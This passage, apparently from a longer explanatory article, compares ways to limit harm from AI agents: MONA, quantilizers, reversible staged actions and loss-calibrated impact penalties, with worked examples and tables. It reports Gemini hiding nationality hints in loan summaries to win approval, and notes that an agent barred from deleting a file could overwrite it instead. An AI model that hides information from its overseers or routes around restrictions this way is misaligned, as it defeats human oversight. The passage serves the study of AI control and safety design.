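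Giving the overseer a better forecaster can backfire, even though AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people over a few weeks. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task. Gemini went back to hiding hints about the nationality in its summaries, because the copy picked them up and made more profitable decisions. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it was so good. Approval has to reflect what the overseer understands and wants, and a forecast of the reward doesn't include that information.

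This also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have withheld approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited. But the loss of ability need not be severe. They prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

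MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. If the overseer mistakenly believes that a disk is empty, the agent earns approval for wiping it, and the company loses its tax program. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage, but wiping a disk takes only one command. MONA helps when the agent can see further ahead than its overseer, but not when neither of them foresees the harm.

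### Choosing among actions that people might take

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposes a more cautious rule than always picking the action with the highest predicted value. A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a company's engineers might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by predicted usefulness and chooses one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

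This limits the expected harm without anyone having to predict it. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything below the best fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. Its own probability P(a) is therefore never more than p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, then

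$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Choosing from the best 10% of actions gives at most ten times the expected harm, and choosing from the best 1% gives at most a hundred times, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked. The limit is the same whether the harm appears after a minute or a year, and it holds even when the agent's predictions of usefulness are wrong.

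Suppose one in 100,000 of the engineers' actions destroys a program worth $60,000, so the expected harm is 60 cents per action. Suppose also that the savings per action follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $50.

| Fraction q | Average saving | Highest possible expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (imitates the engineers) | $100 | $0.60 |
| 10% | $188 | $6 |
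| 1% | $233 | $60 |
| 0.1% | $268 | $600 |

Choosing from the best 1% of actions instead of the best 10% raises the average saving by about $45 and the expected harm by up to $54. The harm reaches its limit only if all the destructive actions rank near the top, which could easily happen here because wiping disks saves more money than switching servers off.

This design relies on the engineers' foresight and on what they have learned from past mistakes. An imitator can copy their actions without acquiring that knowledge. In the earlier example of 1,000 idle servers, an imitator that switched off as many servers as the engineers did, but at random, would cause ten times as many faults. The limit of 1/q would then apply to that more harmful distribution.

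The limit also weakens when harm depends on a combination of steps. In the earlier example, an agent exposes a file through three routine-looking steps. Suppose an engineer would take each step one time in 20, independently of the others, and so would take all three one time in 8,000. A quantilizer that chooses each step from the best 10% can make each one ten times as likely, so it might expose the file one time in eight, a thousand times as often as the engineer. Choosing among complete plans restores the tenfold limit, but the agent then has to predict how useful whole plans will be. If each action causes a separate harm, the total stays within the limit whether the agent chooses individual steps or complete plans.

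MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If 10% of the engineers' actions were disastrous, an agent choosing from the 10% it rates best could pick a disaster every time. Quantilizers also lose most of the benefit of strategies people would rarely try, and they have few examples to draw on in situations no trusted person has faced.

### Acting a little and keeping a way back

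An agent can also act in small, reversible steps and correct its mistakes as they appear, like the agent that switches off a server but keeps its disk. This works only if the agent keeps the disk until any harm has had time to show.

Suppose an agent switches off 100 idle servers, of which 20 are still needed. Of those 20, eight run a job every week, six every month, four every quarter and two once a year. When a server misses a job, someone notices at once and the agent restarts the server. After a waiting period, the agent wipes the disks of the servers that are still off. Storing each disk costs $10 a month.

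| Wait before wiping | Needed servers found in time | Programs lost | Storage for 100 disks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 8 | 12 | $230 |
| 1 month | 14 | 6 | $1,000 |
| 3 months | 18 | 2 | $3,000 |
| 1 year | 20 | 0 | $12,000 |

If one of the last two programs is worth $60,000, waiting the full year is worth the extra $9,000. The agent doesn't have to predict which servers matter, but whoever sets the waiting period has to know that some jobs run only once a year. Otherwise, they might choose three months and not discover the problem until after that period ends.

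Working in stages catches delayed failures early only if the agent waits long enough between batches for them to appear. If the agent switches off ten servers a week, it will have switched off all 100 after ten weeks, possibly before the first quarterly job fails.

For some actions, no waiting period is long enough. Suppose one of the servers sends an alarm when a vaccine freezer gets too warm. If the agent switches that server off, the first sign of the mistake may be spoiled vaccine after the freezer breaks down. Restarting the server is easy but doesn't bring the vaccine back. To avoid this, someone has to find out what the server does before the agent switches it off, or test the alarm while the freezer is still cold.

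Farquhar and colleagues describe similar conditions for repairing an agent that has learned bad behaviour. Its developers have to notice the problem, find a fix that works, and be able to switch the agent off and replace it before the agent does serious damage. They also discuss limiting agents to low-risk actions, for example by preventing an agent from fully deleting a file. But there are usually many ways to get the same result. An agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one, or cancel the account that pays for the file's storage.

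Restricting an agent to reversible actions takes time and money, and it rules out some jobs, since an agent can't take back an email that someone has read. But it replaces a forecast of what will go wrong with two easier estimates, of how long a mistake could stay hidden and how long the agent can still undo it.

### Letting past losses set the penalty

The right weight λ for an impact penalty is hard to choose in advance. Overman and Bayati, whose penalty compares several overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default, let experience set the weight. After each action, the system records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to

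$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where α is the average loss that the developer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one, so λ stays level only if one action in 20 is harmful.

Above some weight λ̄, the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss, so λ can't rise more than one adjustment beyond λ̄. Adding up all the adjustments then gives a limit on the average loss after n actions:

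$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the limit in the example is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The limit holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an opponent chooses them.

The overseers still have to recognise risky actions, but their mistakes mostly make the agent less useful. If they score a harmful action nearly the same as the default, losses raise λ until the agent avoids that action and many harmless ones.

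Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games whose choices carry labels for violations such as deception, theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each focused on a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the available choice with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond the default's. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

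| Rule for choosing actions | Violation rate | Game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. The violation rates came close to their targets, though 100 steps were too few to guarantee that. The game was easier than most real work because every step had an identifiable safest choice and the system learned of each violation immediately.

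The guarantee covers only losses that somebody observes. Overman and Bayati extend it to losses observed within D further actions, which adds D/n to the limit. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day and whose harms can take a year to appear, D is 36,500. After a year of work, n is also 36,500, so D/n is 1 and the limit is above 100%, which guarantees nothing. After ten years, D/n still adds ten percentage points to the limit.

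The guarantee doesn't cover harms that appear even later or that nobody traces to the agent. The system records them as zero, so each one lowers λ as a harmless action would. If only one harm in ten is recorded, an agent that meets its 5% target could be causing harm with half its actions. If the company never connects its missing tax program with a wiped disk, it would be training its agent to wipe more disks.

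Even when the record is complete, λ rises only after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, and they recommend combining the method with checks on individual actions.

The following table compares these designs with impact penalties and look-ahead guardrails.

| Design | Horizon of the forecast it needs | Who must do the forecasting |
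| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact penalty, inaction baseline | From the agent's start to the last effect that should count | The agent's world model |
| Impact penalty, stepwise baseline | From each action to the last effect that should count | The agent's world model |
| Look-ahead guardrail | From each action to the harm | A separate predictor |
| MONA | One step for the agent, the rest of the task for the overseer | The overseer, during training |
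| Quantilizer | None for harm, but as far as the benefits for ranking actions | The people whose actions the agent samples, for harm; the agent, for benefits |
| Reversible and staged action | Until the next check, plus an estimate of how long mistakes can stay hidden | Whoever sets the waiting period |
| Penalty calibrated from losses | None for setting the weight, but far enough to tell risky actions from the default | The overseers who score each action |
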